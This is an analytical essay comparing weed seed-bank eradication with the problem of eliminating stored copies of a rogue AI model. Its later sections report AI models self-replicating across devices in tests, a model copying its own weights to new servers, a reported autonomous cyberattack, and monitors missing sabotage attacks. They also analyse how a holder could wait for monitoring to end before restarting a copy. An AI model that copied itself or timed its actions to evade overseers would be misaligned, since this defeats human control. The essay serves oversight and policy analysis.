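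The 2019 paper concludes that the seed bank is unlikely to last beyond eight years, but the same rate of loss would leave about 0.8 living seeds per square metre by then. Even if the original density applied to only 100 square metres, the expected number of living seeds would take about 17 years to fall to one. The paper acknowledges that the seeds become practically undetectable at low densities, and reports that searchers sometimes missed large plants, which can add new seed. Batchelor and colleagues describe the population as still subject to eradication. Eradication still looks realistic, but the programme's test of five years without a plant could be too short.

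A coordinated programme against boneseed began in 2007, and by 2008 all 35 known infestations were under active management. But staff depended on short-term grants, and in 2019 the money for searching the urban sites ran out. Before work resumed, mature plants refilled the seed bank at several of those sites, which Batchelor and colleagues say undid many hours of earlier control. The programme has had no dedicated funding since 2022. They still consider eradication feasible with at least 1,900 hours of surveying, provided the work starts immediately and continues without interruption.

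### Does dormancy cause failure, or only delay?

The most persistent seed, such as American dragonhead's, defeats eradication directly, because the population outlasts anything people can do to it. But few of the weeds in these comparisons are likely to have seed that lasts as long.

Alternatively, dormancy may make programmes so long that something else ends them. A change of government, the loss of a grant or the retirement of a coordinator is unlikely in any one year but quite likely over thirty. Suppose a programme starts with a million seeds in the soil, never misses a plant, and has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its funding for good.

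| Annual seed survival | Years until one seed is expected | Chance that funding lasts that long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 62 | 4% |

In this example, every programme that fails does so for lack of funding, yet seed lifetime still predicts the outcome very well. A correlation between seed lifetime and failure therefore cannot show which view is right. The reasons programmes stopped, and the results of those that continued, are more useful evidence.

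Programmes that kept their support for decades have sometimes worn down very persistent weeds. Queensland took 39 years to clear bitterweed, and Congress has paid for work on witchweed since 1957. These cases support the view that dormancy mainly delays eradication. Boneseed fits this view too, and it shows that dormancy also makes each gap in funding more expensive. If kochia sets seed in a season without crews, most of that seed is dead a year later, but a boneseed plant can shed up to 50,000 seeds in a year, and some of them may survive for nine years.

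But neither view explains most of the programmes that New Zealand dropped. Those ended within a few years, before staff were likely to give up because of long-lived seed, because the weed was in far more places than staff had thought. Buried seed can hide infestations from surveyors, but it was not the cause for at least two species, Darwin's barberry and kangaroo thorn. Howell notes that the newly found infestations of both contained adult plants, so earlier searchers had overlooked them.

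On this evidence, the size of an invasion and how completely a programme has mapped it probably determine the outcome of more eradication attempts than seed lifetime does. Seed lifetime matters most in programmes that have already found nearly all the plants, because it then determines how many more years of funding they need.

### Programmes that never began and successes that came too soon

All these studies may understate the effect of dormancy, because they include only programmes that somebody chose to start. EPPO lists a weed's biology among the factors to assess before deciding whether eradication is feasible, and New Zealand's Department of Conservation ranked its candidates by feasibility. Kochia was described in 1993 as a suitable target partly because its seeds were short-lived.

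Weeds with very persistent seed are therefore probably scarce in the data, and those that do appear may be unusual. If officials try to eradicate such a weed only when the infestation is tiny and easy to reach, those advantages will offset its long-lived seed, and seed lifetime will seem to make little difference to whether eradication succeeds.

Premature declarations of success also hide the effect of dormancy. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley write in *Invasive species eradication* that managers usually use ad hoc rules to decide when to declare success, so a programme can be recorded as a success while living seed remains in the ground. California used a three-year rule, as did the kochia programme at first. At a few kochia sites, plants came up after four or five years with none, longer than the seeds were thought to live. Dodd and Randall recommended extending the wait to five years, which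 might still have missed some of these plants.

California's campaigns against the oriental fruit fly show how lenient criteria can distort the record of eradications. *The failure of success* reports that the state's criteria for declaring the fly eliminated were easy to meet, and that the fly was repeatedly detected in the same areas at shorter and shorter intervals. Some of those flies may have been new arrivals, and dormancy may have played no part. But the fly may also have been present throughout, in which case a researcher who counted each declaration as a separate success would have recorded several eradications when there were none.

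## Whether stored copies of an AI model resemble a seed bank

People can store an AI model as a file and run it again years later. This could make a rogue AI, meaning one operating outside anyone's control, harder to eliminate. Shutting down every computer running it would leave any stored copies intact, much as pulling up every visible weed leaves the seeds in the soil.

### What a weight file is and what it needs

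Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model responds to input. These numbers are stored in ordinary computer files. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, used a compressed model with one billion parameters that took up 768 MB. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 16 billion parameters, which would fill about 32 GB at two bytes each. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models, whose weights anyone may download, at around 1 TB, which fits on a portable drive.

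A stored copy of an AI model does nothing by itself. Running it takes a computer with enough memory for the weights, a program that does the calculations, electricity, and a person or another program to start it.

Those requirements are modest for a small model. Saxton's model ran on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, although it made errors, such as trying to switch on a garage light that did not exist. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe larger tests at the AI company Anthropic. The team split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or very roughly 18 words a minute.

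The most capable models need specialised chips, usually GPUs, but running a model takes far fewer of them than training it. Barnett says a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few.

### Survival

Seeds die in the soil because their tissue deteriorates, and even in Beal's bottles most of the mullein seeds were dead after 141 years. The numbers in a model's weight file do not deteriorate, but a copy can be lost when the device storing it fails. Hard drives often fail within about a decade of regular use, and makers of archive tape commonly quote lifetimes of up to 30 years in good storage. A forgotten copy may therefore last no longer than many weed seeds.

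A maintained copy can last much longer, because its keeper can copy the file exactly to a new drive. The keeper can check the new copy with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) uses hashes to record exactly which weights its experiments produced.

If a drive has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, a single copy that nobody maintains has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. If someone keeps three copies on separate drives and replaces any failed drive at the end of each year, the file is lost only if all three fail in the same year. That has a one in 8,000 chance of happening each year, so the file has about a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century. This assumes that the drives fail independently, but a fire could destroy all three. A seed of American dragonhead, the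 most persistent species in the Alaskan trial, would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century at its measured annual survival of 0.98.

Old weights may become less useful as hardware and rival models advance, but that is not physical decay.

### Starting a stored copy

In most seed banks, some seeds germinate each year without human help, whereas a file of model weights stays inactive until a person or a running program loads it. Broomrape seeds and potato cyst nematode eggs are closer comparisons, since most of them do not germinate or hatch until a host's roots grow nearby, but they then do so automatically. Governments can at least try to persuade or deter the people who hold copies of a model.

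However, germination also helps to empty a seed bank, because each seedling that a crew pulls up leaves one seed fewer in the soil. Starting a model leaves its file intact, so shutting down the restarted copy would not reduce the number of stored ones. Stored models also have no equivalent of the ethylene that crews used against witchweed, which made buried seeds germinate and die. In the depletion formula, N·s^t, the annual survival s of a well-kept file is almost exactly one, so the number of copies falls only if people delete them.

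Host denial has a closer equivalent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests developing models that can run only on specific hardware, so that leaked weights would be hard to use. Authorities could then control the hardware, much as South Australian farmers kept broomrape away from its hosts. Unlike broomrape seed, which eventually dies without a host, the files would remain usable, so authorities would have to control the hardware for as long as copies might exist.

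A restarted model may differ from the original AI in ways that matter. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an AI agent with a coherent set of goals may consist of more than its weights, because it may also depend on shared memory, its current context or a group of subagents. If a system went rogue because of something in its weights, a fresh copy could well do the same. If the cause was an instruction or something in its memory, a copy without it might behave normally. Investigators would need to know the cause before judging whether a stored file was dangerous.

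### The number of copies

A weed has to grow and flower before it can add seed to the bank, which gives a crew time to find it, but people can copy an AI model's weight file without running the model. If every holder gave a copy to somebody new in each round, one copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds.

Many copies of a model may exist before its developer finishes training it. Barnett points out that training normally uses many instances of the weights on different chips and saves numerous checkpoints. Some of these are unfinished, but an early checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final version.

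The number of independent holders matters more than the number of files. A company can delete a thousand copies in its own data centre with one decision, but if a thousand people hold one copy each, all of them have to agree to delete it. The table shows the chance that every copy is gone if each holder independently has a 95 or 99 per cent chance of having deleted all their copies.

| Independent holders | All copies gone at 95% each | All copies gone at 99% each |
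|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.004% |

The same arithmetic applies to a weed programme that releases its land one paddock at a time. The programme's managers know where the paddocks are, but authorities may not know everyone who holds a file.

### Detection

People searching for a rogue AI would look for signs that a model is running, just as weed surveyors look for seedlings rather than buried seed. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of trace, including unusual outputs, unexpected network connections and records of computing purchases, that might reveal an AI system outside human control. Most of these traces come from an active system, and the rest mainly from organisations that buy, deploy or report on AI. An unused model file on a private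 drive would produce almost none of them.

A survey that looks for running systems and cannot detect inactive files has a sensitivity of zero for those files in the formula for the probability of absence. The survey therefore does not change the probability that no stored copy exists, however carefully people search.

Bollinger and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting advanced models that are in use. They consider traffic to a few cloud companies the most reliable place to look, because the most capable systems do much of their reasoning on those companies' computers. They acknowledge that outsiders can see less when a model runs entirely on its owner's machines. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the most capable AI remains in the cloud.

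An inspector with permission to examine a drive can search it more thoroughly than someone taking soil cores can search a field, because a program can check the whole drive for a known file. The difficulty is knowing which drives to examine and getting access to them.

### Replenishment

Weed programmes stop new seed by killing plants before they flower, but any existing copy of a model can be copied again, and after a public release people can obtain copies faster than any programme could visit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot roll back a public release. It also reports that leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are less than a year ahead of open ones.

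People also modify the weights they download. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) reports that altered versions advertised as "uncensored" appear within days of a major release. An eradication programme would have to decide whether such versions count as the same AI, because they could keep the behaviour that made the original dangerous.

A developer can also publish the means to train a similar model. Besides the weights, the Instella-MoE release included the training code, settings and data mixture. Someone with that information and enough computing power could train a very similar model even if every copy of the original were gone.

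Eventually, developers may be able to build an equally capable model without the recipe. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that takes 10,000 GPUs today would take about 120 in four years. This would matter a great deal to a government whose real aim was to keep anyone from having an AI that capable, even though the new model would be a different one and wouldn't mean that eliminating the first had failed.

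### What "The Closing Window" argues

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *The Closing Window* in August 2026. It examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It focuses mainly on "catastrophically dangerous" models, including those that people could modify into such a system or use to help build one.

The central argument is that governments can control a model's training much more easily than its use. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of chips, which governments can find fairly easily. Once the model exists, they would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including small ones.

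In the first of Barnett's three situations, only the developer has the weights. The developer could delete them but could not prove to other countries that no copy remained. Even tamper-proof records of the training might not rule out a secret copy, and the developer would be in a better position than any outsider to make one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He recommends monitoring the developer's computers and watching for leaks once such a model is created, but warns that the weights might have left before the surveillance began.

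In the second, a limited group has the weights. Authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

In the third case, the developer has released the weights publicly, or someone has secretly taken them. If the model can run on an unmonitored cluster, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using it. Barnett thinks a dangerous model very probably could run on one, because frontier models are small compared with the clusters that train them. He classifies the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

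The argument is strongest on verification. Nobody can inspect every drive in the world, and a government that suspects a rival of keeping a copy has little reason to believe a denial. The claim about unmonitored clusters depends more on circumstances, because it assumes that plenty of suitable hardware remains outside anyone's control. Barnett himself thinks governments could limit such hardware by tracking chips. Deletion can also succeed without being verified, since a developer that deleted its only copies would have eliminated the model even if its rivals never believed it.

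Western Australia had similar difficulty proving that golden nematode was gone, but its inspectors could grow potatoes in suspect soil to reveal any living eggs. No comparable test would reveal an unused copy of an AI model's weights.

### Evidence that an AI could keep itself going

A person can keep a copy of a model's weights without help from the model. A separate concern is that an AI might copy its own weights to other computers and restart after people shut it down.

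Evidence from 2025 suggested that models were not close to replicating themselves reliably. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested them on the separate steps involved and found them weak at replicating onto new computers and keeping access to them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues similarly found that persistence had appeared only in certain laboratory settings, and that models could not reliably complete key steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model that had the opportunity copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Some of this evidence was already dated, since the report's chart of replication skills covers Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was almost a year old by then, and the older GPT-4o.

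*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) showed self-replication in controlled tests. Scientific American also described a self-spreading program built on a freely available model. Its creators kept the program inside an isolated virtual environment.

Zhou and Freeman's October tests included a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expected such a system to spread slowly but be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off.

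These tests were easier than real-world conditions would be. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. In Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), the software executive Gregory Kurtzer objects that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The tests are good evidence that models can carry out the steps under favourable conditions, but weak evidence about how often a model would succeed against ordinary defences or whether it would try without instructions.

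A cyberattack outside the laboratory has also been attributed to AI models. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that a system trained to look for security weaknesses hacked another company on its own. A month earlier, Bollinger and colleagues had written that there were no confirmed real-world cases of AI operating outside human control. But the attack alone does not show that a model can leave lasting copies of itself behind, because a model can attack someone else's computers while its weights stay on its developer's.

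### Large models and few holders

The most common reply to these worries is that powerful models are too large to copy easily. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Models that large have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down more easily. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* accepts much of this, noting that a rogue frontier system would need to obtain or recreate its weights and might need specialised infrastructure.

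This is compatible with Barnett's claim that a few GPUs can run a frontier model. A few GPUs are a tiny share of what training requires, but they are expensive, specialised equipment that a household doesn't have. A stored copy of a very large model could therefore run in only a limited number of places, though probably too many for anyone to monitor completely today.

A model's large file size is more of an obstacle to the model spreading by itself than to a person keeping a copy. Moving a terabyte across a monitored network may attract attention, but someone who already has the file doesn't need to move it. Size also offers less protection as small models improve, because a small model that can do what once required a large one will run on many more machines.

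Bollinger and colleagues give another reason to worry less about stolen weights. Models increasingly gain capability by using more computing power while they work on a problem, so access to computers is becoming more important relative to possession of the weights. Someone with the weights of an advanced model and only a few chips could run it, but might get much less out of it than its developer does.

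The difficulty of eliminating a model probably depends most on how many people hold a copy. If a developer has kept the model's weights private and secure, there may be only a handful of places to check, and the task is more like clearing a small, well-mapped infestation than clearing a weed that has spread across a state. The developer could delete every copy much faster than a crew could clear even a small patch of weeds, provided that it wanted to and nobody had taken a copy.

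Neither condition is certain to be met. Barnett expects people to disagree about how dangerous a capable model is, and someone who has a copy and thinks the danger is exaggerated has a reason to keep it, because it is valuable. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model, a programme would have to rely mainly on controlling the hardware and watching for copies in use.

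## How long one would have to watch for a restarted AI

Suppose authorities have shut down every running copy of a rogue AI and are watching for it to reappear. A weed programme would count years without new plants until the last seed had probably died. The depletion formula gives the length of that wait by dividing by −ln s, where s is annual survival. For a well-kept model file, s is one, so −ln s is zero and the wait is infinite, even for a single copy.

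Years without a detected restart still count as evidence. If somebody might start a stored copy at any time, then the longer nobody sees one start, the less likely it is that a copy exists. A monitoring period based on that evidence alone would have to be very long.

### A waiting time for copies that do not decay

In this example with made-up numbers, there is an even chance that one dormant copy remains after the shutdown. If one does, the chance that a person or program starts it is a steady 2 per cent a year, and the authorities always detect it when it starts.

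Imagine 200 such situations, 100 with a copy and 100 without. The 100 without a copy stay silent for ever. Of the 100 with a copy, 100 × e^(−0.02t) are still silent after t years, where e is the mathematical constant. The chance that a copy remains after t silent years is therefore

e^(−0.02t) / [1 + e^(−0.02t)].

This equals 5 per cent when e^(−0.02t) = 1/19, which gives t = ln 19 / 0.02, or about 147 years. The first ten years without any sign of a restart lower the chance only from 50 to 45 per cent.

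Now suppose that the dormant unit can also die, as a seed can, at a rate that would by itself halve its chance of survival every year. That rate is ln 2, or 0.693, so the unit leaves dormancy at a total rate of 0.713 a year. About 97.2 per cent of those departures are silent deaths, and the rest are wakings. If D = e^(−0.713t) is the chance that a unit is still dormant after t years, the chance that one remains after t years of silence is

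D / [1 + D + 0.972(1 − D)].

This reaches 5 per cent when D is 0.0987, after about three and a quarter years. By then, about 10 of the 100 units are still dormant, 88 have died unnoticed and only two or three have woken. Almost all the reassurance comes from the unnoticed deaths, and without them the same surveys would take 45 times as long to give the same confidence.

| Chance that a dormant unit survives a year, if it does not wake | Years of silence needed |
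|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 95% | 34 |
| 100% | 147 |

The 95 per cent row corresponds to a forgotten copy on a drive with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year. Monitoring for forgotten copies can therefore end, but only after decades. A copy that somebody maintains belongs in the bottom row.

Nobody has measured how often people restart old model files, so the 2 per cent figure isn't based on anything like a burial trial. The wait is inversely proportional to that rate. If a copy is restarted at a rate of 50 per cent a year, six years of silence are enough, but at 0.2 per cent the wait is almost 1,500 years. Impatient holders soon reveal their copies by restarting them, so the longer the silence lasts, the more likely any remaining copy is to belong to a patient holder, just as long-lived seeds make up a growing share of an ageing seed bank.

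The wait also depends on how likely it is that a copy survived the shutdown. If the chance was 90 per cent, the wait at the 2 per cent rate rises from 147 years to 257. If it was only 10 per cent, because few people ever had the file, the wait falls to 37 years.

The assumption that authorities always notice a restart is generous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested a system that monitors its own models for sabotage against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, each repeated ten times. The system missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. If a restarted copy had the same even chance of escaping notice for good, 50 of the 100 copies in the example would eventually be running unseen. The chance that a copy exists could then never fall below one in three, however long authorities went without detecting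 one.

To get below 5 per cent at all, the authorities would have to catch about 95 per cent of restarts. They might have many chances to catch an active AI, and an ordinary one might not try to hide. But an outside agency could usually see much less of what a model does than the company running it can.

### A holder who waits for the monitoring to end

All these calculations assume that waking doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. This is true of seeds, because a survey team's visit doesn't affect whether they germinate.

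A person who keeps a copy of a model can find out whether the authorities are still looking for it. If that person plans to start the copy only after monitoring ends, the authorities will detect nothing whether or not the copy exists, so the lack of detections is not evidence that it is gone. If the chance that a copy remains is 50% at the start, it will still be 50% after a year or a thousand years of monitoring. The same is true if the holder is another AI system that can follow events.

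No weed or pest on record waits for monitoring to end before it reappears. The nearest case is the Californian field where broomrape reappeared after more than two decades, once tomatoes were growing there again. The seed needed a host to germinate, so managers could have drawn it out earlier by planting tomatoes under supervision. Someone holding a copy of the AI and waiting for monitoring to end could ignore a similar test if they recognised it as one.

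Authorities would not know which kind of holder they faced. Suppose that 80 of the 100 copies wake at random and the other 20 belong to people who are waiting. After a very long silence, the 80 can be ruled out because they would have woken by then. That leaves the 20 and the 100 situations that never had a copy, so the chance that a copy exists can never fall below 20/120, or about 17 per cent. The 5 per cent target can be reached only if no more than about one holder in 19 is waiting.

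Weed programmes announce when they finish, but announcing the end of a watch for a restarted AI would tell anyone waiting with a stored copy when to start it. The authorities could instead keep the date secret or continue occasional checks, so that holders would not know when a restart would go unnoticed. They could also look for evidence that does not depend on a restart, such as an informant's report or a drive found in a search.

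Waiting also has drawbacks for the holder, who may die, lose the drive or have a change of mind before monitoring ends. If ordinary models have overtaken the stored one by then, starting it may bring little advantage and add little danger. These are reasons to expect some holders to give up, but the authorities cannot use them to determine when it would be safe to stop monitoring.

### Containing a rogue AI without eliminating it

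*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats this as a problem for emergency planners. It covers catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly, and divides the response into two steps. The first step, containment, stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The AI may survive containment in a confined or inactive state. The second step, threat neutralization, removes it.

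The authorities have to neutralize the threat before they lift their restrictions. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher argues, they return to the conditions that existed before containment, with a threat nearly as large. A weed crew makes the same mistake if it kills every plant in a paddock and then lets the host plants grow back over a full seed bank.

Gruetzemacher mainly worries that a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices, which could start again when restrictions relax. This might not require planning, because a system that was running before a shutdown could resume when its machines came back on. The paper presents this as a possibility to prepare for and cites no case in which it has happened.

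Governments could deal with dormant copies, almost regardless of how the copies behaved, by leaving some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely or by replacing the network and computing equipment on which copies might be hiding. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would give nearly complete confidence that no copies remained, but doubts that governments would attempt it unless the disaster had already come close to threatening human survival. A hidden AI would probably give no sign of itself, so people would be strongly tempted to switch the old equipment back on.

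Keeping the restrictions could also be ruinous. Gruetzemacher expects losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shocks to supply chains. Shutting down power would be worse, and could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The damage grows for as long as neutralization takes, so a long monitoring period under full restrictions is not cautious in the way that five extra years of weed surveys would be.

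The framework lacks a stopping rule. It calls for authorities to maintain each emergency measure until they have verified that the threat is gone, but it leaves the methods of detection and verification to future work. Verification is the hardest part when copies of the AI do not decay.

The paper suggests that after an incident, computers could restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis before returning to normal use. This would help a little. Like growing potatoes in a greenhouse to make nematode eggs hatch, it restores some of the conditions for an AI to restart, in a place where that would do less harm. It might reveal copies that resume automatically, but not a copy whose holder was waiting for normal service to return.

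### What emergency measures could reach

An emergency measure that destroyed dormant copies would remove the need to wait. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, assesses three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most violent method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

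The pulse might not destroy the computers. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the field about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks the overall damage is impossible to predict without setting off a real pulse. Stored copies would be especially hard to destroy, because the damage depends partly on whether a device is switched on and how much cable is attached to it. An unplugged drive in a metal cabinet would be one of the likelier things to survive.

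Another option is to shut down the internet. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that operate them have their headquarters in the United States. But if these servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day because many other computers keep local copies of the directory. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned.

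Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would at best contain a rogue AI. People would still have to eradicate it by some other means and organise that work without the internet. The shutdown would not affect a copy on an offline drive.

The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue one. Some would compete with it for computing power, and others would find and delete it. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, thinks such programs would be more useful for neutralization than for containment. A program that searches for the rogue AI could in principle find an inactive file, but only on a machine it could reach. A pulse or an internet shutdown would not find such a file. Nobody has built a search program for this purpose, and Vermeer warns that a program free enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

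Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, which makes prevention much more important. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would do far less harm.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US authorities could not at present cut the power to a rogue AI both quickly and lawfully. They might not know where it was running, and the legal route would probably go through the courts. Backup power could also keep the site running, as it did when data centres lost their grid connection in two recent events. Their analysis covers only systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Cutting the power may stop an AI at a known site, but it does not affect copies elsewhere.

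### Controlling the computers instead of the copies

A better response is a form of host denial, because surviving copies do not matter if nobody can run them. Control over computers would stop a holder who waits as well as one who tries to run a copy right away, and authorities would not need to know how many copies existed.

Barnett describes a demanding system in which governments find existing AI chips, track new ones and gather every cluster able to run a dangerous model into monitored data centres. Inspectors must then detect forbidden uses or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Rival countries must be able to check one another, including at military sites. As a last resort, they could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the benefits of safe AI.

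Some facts favour such a system. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Chips could also enforce some of the rules. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to cooperate to put it in every advanced chip, and the chips that people already own would not have it.

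Present rules do not come close to this. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main legal thresholds concern the computing power used to train a model and place no duties on running one. The European Union's threshold, for example, is 10^25 calculations during training, but a person who starts a stored copy does no training.

Ansari also rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial operation. This finding holds only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings concern large commercial providers, so they have little bearing on someone with a private computer. A person hiding a copy would probably avoid those providers.

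Small models are the most difficult case. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which can run on consumer hardware. Using test scores for more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the size needed to reach one particular score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests, so the size needed for useful work could have fallen less.

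Puri then estimated the computing power needed for harmful campaigns such as disinformation, targeted email fraud and voice cloning. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for every campaign in the study. A limit low enough to stop these campaigns would also stop ordinary tasks such as transcribing customer calls or predicting protein structures, because each of those tasks needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. South Australian farmers faced the same trade-off when they tried to remove broomrape's hosts from pasture.

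Puri was studying people who misuse models, not AIs acting on their own. But a chip that can transcribe calls can run a small model for anyone, so the overlap would matter in either case.

Computing controls could still be worthwhile if only large models were capable of catastrophe. Authorities could then tolerate small models on household computers and concentrate on the specialised equipment that large ones need. It is uncertain how long that would last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues from a theoretical model that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so very large models should lose much of their lead. If so, people with modest equipment would eventually be able to run models almost as capable as the best available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that people can improve an existing model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less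 than 1 per cent of the computing power used in the original training.

A stored copy of an AI becomes easier to restart over time, because more machines can run it as consumer computers become more powerful and people find better ways to compress models. Controls that are adequate in the first year may have to cover far more equipment by the twentieth.

### A programme that ends and surveillance that does not

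Permanent surveillance need not cost vastly more than a finite programme. Suppose that each costs $1 million a year and that a government discounts future spending by 3 per cent a year. Ten years of payments are worth about $8.5 million today, and payments that never end are worth about $33 million. For a sufficiently dangerous AI, four times the price might be easy to justify. (The yearly cost of watching the world's computers would of course be much higher than that of watching paddocks.)

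Keeping surveillance going is harder than paying for it. If a programme has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its funding for good, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and about a one in 1,900 chance of lasting 147 years. At that rate, a programme that has to last for ever is certain to fail.

A lapse also does more harm with a stored AI than with a weed. A weed crew that loses its funding after ten years has at least shrunk the seed bank, so the next crew has less to do. If surveillance for a stored AI lapses after ten years, every copy that somebody has maintained still works.

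Surveillance of computers would also intrude on many more people than weed inspections do, since inspectors walk over the land of a limited number of farmers. Ansari notes that monitoring each use of a model affects privacy more directly than monitoring its training, and the small models that are hardest to control run on people's home computers.

The cost model for weed surveys shows how different watching for a weed is from watching for a restarted AI. In the model, how long to keep surveying depends on r, the chance that the weed lasts another year without anyone finding it. For a copy of an AI whose holder is waiting to restart it, r is one, so the expected cost of an escape is the same however long the surveys last. The cheapest plan is then not to survey at all.

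That would be the wrong conclusion if the surveillance is what keeps the holder waiting. Each year of watching then delays the AI's restart by another year, and is worth funding as long as it costs less than the harm it postpones. In weed management terms, this is containment rather than eradication, so the work never finishes. A government could still review its surveillance at fixed intervals to see whether defences had improved or ordinary models had made the stored one obsolete. Either would be a better reason to stop than many years without any sign of a restart.
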